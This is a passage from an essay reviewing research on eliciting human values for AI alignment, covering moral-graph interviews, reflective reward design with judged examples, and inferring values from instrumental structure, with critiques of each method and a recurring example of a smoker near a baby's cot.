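Edelman and colleagues criticise written value statements because free text can contain anything, a problem separate from the gap between moral forecasts and conduct. "Family values" may be shorthand for a considered view about raising children, or just a sign of which side someone is on. In a long conversation with an AI system, people may also accept suggestions that the system then treats as evidence of what they wanted all along.

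In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) try to get past slogans by asking people how they choose. They start from the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea that values are criteria for choosing that are not merely instrumental. For example, someone choosing a restaurant to meet an old friend may check whether it is open and whether it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion expresses something she cherishes.

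Their procedure has two stages. First, a chatbot built on GPT-4 asks each participant what an AI assistant should consider when it answers a difficult question. One question comes from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and another from a parent whose son won't do his homework. If a participant offers a slogan, the chatbot asks what good thing lies behind it, or asks about a time when they acted on it and what they paid attention to. It turns the answers into a "values card", a short list of things to attend to, which the participant can edit.

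In the second stage, GPT-4 writes stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another, and participants say whether that person has become wiser. "Wiser" means that the new value clarifies what was important in the old one, or balances it against other concerns. If a majority agrees, the program draws an arrow from the old value to the new one in that context. The values and arrows form a moral graph. The researchers find the leading values with PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages. If people judge A wiser than B, and C wiser than A, the votes for A also raise C's ranking.

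Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 people who were representative of the United States in age, sex and politics. The median participant took 15 minutes. Their judgements about which values were wiser formed a graph of 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. About 89 per cent felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought their own value had ended up in a fair place. On the abortion question, the value that women with relevant experience expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose towards the top as votes accumulated, although nobody had labelled these women as experts. In a simple count of votes, it would have slipped slightly. This example is encouraging but covers only one value on one question.

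People with opposed politics produced an impressively coherent graph about abortion, but some of their agreement may come from the method. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change from one value to another look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that its biases could sway participants. A stricter test would show some participants a story in which the change runs the other way. If they also judged that change wise, the arrows would reflect the stories more than the values. Choice blindness also makes the high approval figures less reassuring, since people may feel well represented by a card that a fluent interviewer has written for them.

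Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether the cards apply beyond the question that prompted them. Participants were as willing to select values that others had expressed about a different question as values expressed about the same one, at 38 per cent in both cases. The researchers take this as evidence that the values generalise, but it could also mean that many cards are agreeable enough to suit almost any question.

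A more basic problem is that the format excludes some moral convictions. A participant who begins with "abortion is murder" is making a claim about what is right, and she may have thought about it for years. The card records what she would attend to when advising the girl, perhaps finding her an older person to talk to, but omits the claim. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that conflicts between values are often illusory because one side has offered a slogan instead of a value. That is sometimes true, but treating such claims as slogans makes agreement easier by leaving out what people disagree about. The interview might similarly turn the smoker's "it's wrong to smoke by the cot" into a card about noticing the baby's breathing and finding chances to step outside. The card would record what she cares about but not her judgement of what she does.

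Klingefjord and colleagues also acknowledge that they sampled only Americans, that the best values for an AI system may differ from the best values for a person in the same position, and that they had not yet trained a model on the graph and tested how it behaved. Nobody checked participants' descriptions of their past choices against what they had done.

Edelman and colleagues build on this work in a 2025 paper, which describes the moral graph as one example of a thick model of value. They suggest several tests for what counts as a value. A value might have to be part of living well, come from real moral situations, hold up from many points of view, or improve on an earlier value by correcting an error or omission. For example, an assistant might establish that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy, not the longest possible life. But an error that everyone shares, like that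 of the parents in 1950, could still pass these tests.

### Teaching by judging examples

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) ask people to judge particular cases and then question them about their judgements. In their first study, 21 participants watched a simulated agent gather apples on a small grid where other agents owned orchards. Each participant said whether the agent's behaviour was respectful and why. The researchers then used a language model, GPT-3.5, to guess which features of the behaviour she was relying on, suggest others she might have overlooked, and prompt her for her reaction. They also used it to question her about the case that was hardest for it to classify. Finally, the model used the whole conversation to classify new cases on her behalf.

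Nine other participants went through the same procedure with Moral Machine dilemmas about self-driving cars. In both studies, Blair and colleagues compared the full procedure with a version that collected judgements and explanations but had no reflective conversation. They also trained simple neural networks on up to 30 judgements from each person. The table shows the percentage of new cases on which each method agreed with the participant. The apple figures weight respectful and disrespectful behaviour equally, so guessing scores about 50.

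| Method | Respect among apple-pickers | Self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective conversation | 68 | 65 |
| Explanations without reflection | 59 | 53 |
| Network trained on one person's 30 judgements | 59 | 79 |
| Network trained on everyone's judgements | 48 | 77 |

Reflection helped in both studies, though the car study had only nine people, too few to tell how much it helped there. The results from the two networks suggest that a personal method is worth the trouble when people disagree. People's judgements about respect differed so much that pooling them was useless. Some people cared only about whether the agent stayed in its own quarter of the grid, while others used as many as seven features. People agreed more about the cars, and there a network that simply learned from 30 judgements clearly beat the conversation.

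Several participants revised their idea of respect after reading the model's suggestions, so the conversation changed some people's standards as well as uncovering them. Blair and colleagues consider this a benefit, because they think people often construct their preferences in unfamiliar situations instead of drawing on existing ones. They may be right, but it complicates the comparison. Participants judged the test cases after the conversation, so if it had drawn them towards features the model suggested, their judgements would have been easier for the model to predict. Asking some participants to judge the test cases without a conversation would help to show how much the model had influenced the standards it learned. The participants also all came from one university.

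Even so, judging examples could reveal a standard that the smoker regularly breaks, because judging them takes no willpower. She could look at scenes of other people smoking on a balcony, in a kitchen with the door shut, or beside a cot, and say which of them are doing wrong. Her answers would also define the standard more precisely than "it's wrong to smoke near a baby" does. A program would also need to show her scenes of her own evenings, in case she judges strangers more strictly than herself.

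### From one value to another

No interview covers everything a person cares about. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, says that he would hate to find a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never had a chance to show it. He is just as confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, feels the same way. He infers this from other things that people value, such as their health. He argues that machines could make similar inferences, because people value many things as a means to other things they value. Someone who wants to avoid flu and believes that a vaccine helps will probably value being vaccinated.

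His formula for the value of an outcome o adds its intrinsic value, r(o), to the difference it makes to other outcomes x that the person cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x),

where Impact(o, x) is the expected value of x and its alternative if o happens, minus their expected value if o doesn't happen. The probabilities are the person's own. Suppose that a cigarette beside the cot gives the smoker pleasure worth 3, and that she would count it as a loss of 100 if her baby got bronchitis. If she believes that her smoking raises the risk from 10 to 15 per cent, the impact is −15 − (−10) = −5, and the value of smoking there is 3 − 5 = −2. A program that knew how she felt about the baby's health, and what she believed about smoke, could work this out without ever having seen her near a cot.

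De Font-Reaulx thinks that inverse reinforcement learning has neglected such inferences because a standard utility function records how much someone values each thing but not why. A program that observes a woman getting vaccinated may infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. It would then have no basis for predicting that she will wash her hands during a flu outbreak.

This is a good account of how people understand one another, and it would let a program infer much more from a short conversation. De Font-Reaulx's argument is theoretical and includes no experiment. The program would still need some values to start from, and it could explain them wrongly. For example, a nurse may get vaccinated only because her hospital insists. The argument also concerns wants as much as ethics, since De Font-Reaulx invites readers to substitute "desire" or "preference" for "value". A duty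 to keep a promise, however, may not depend on any further outcome that the promise serves.

Because the formula uses the person's own beliefs, her mistakes affect the answer. If the smoker thinks that smoke can't hurt a baby, the impact is zero and smoking by the cot is worth 3 to her. With accurate beliefs, it would be worth −2. De Font-Reaulx describes a similar case, in which someone values smoking only because he wrongly thinks it hardly affects his health, and leaves open whether an AI system should help him smoke. In the case of the baby, an assistant could explain the risk to the smoker and ask her again. It would have to avoid telling her what she now thinks, because she might agree with that too.
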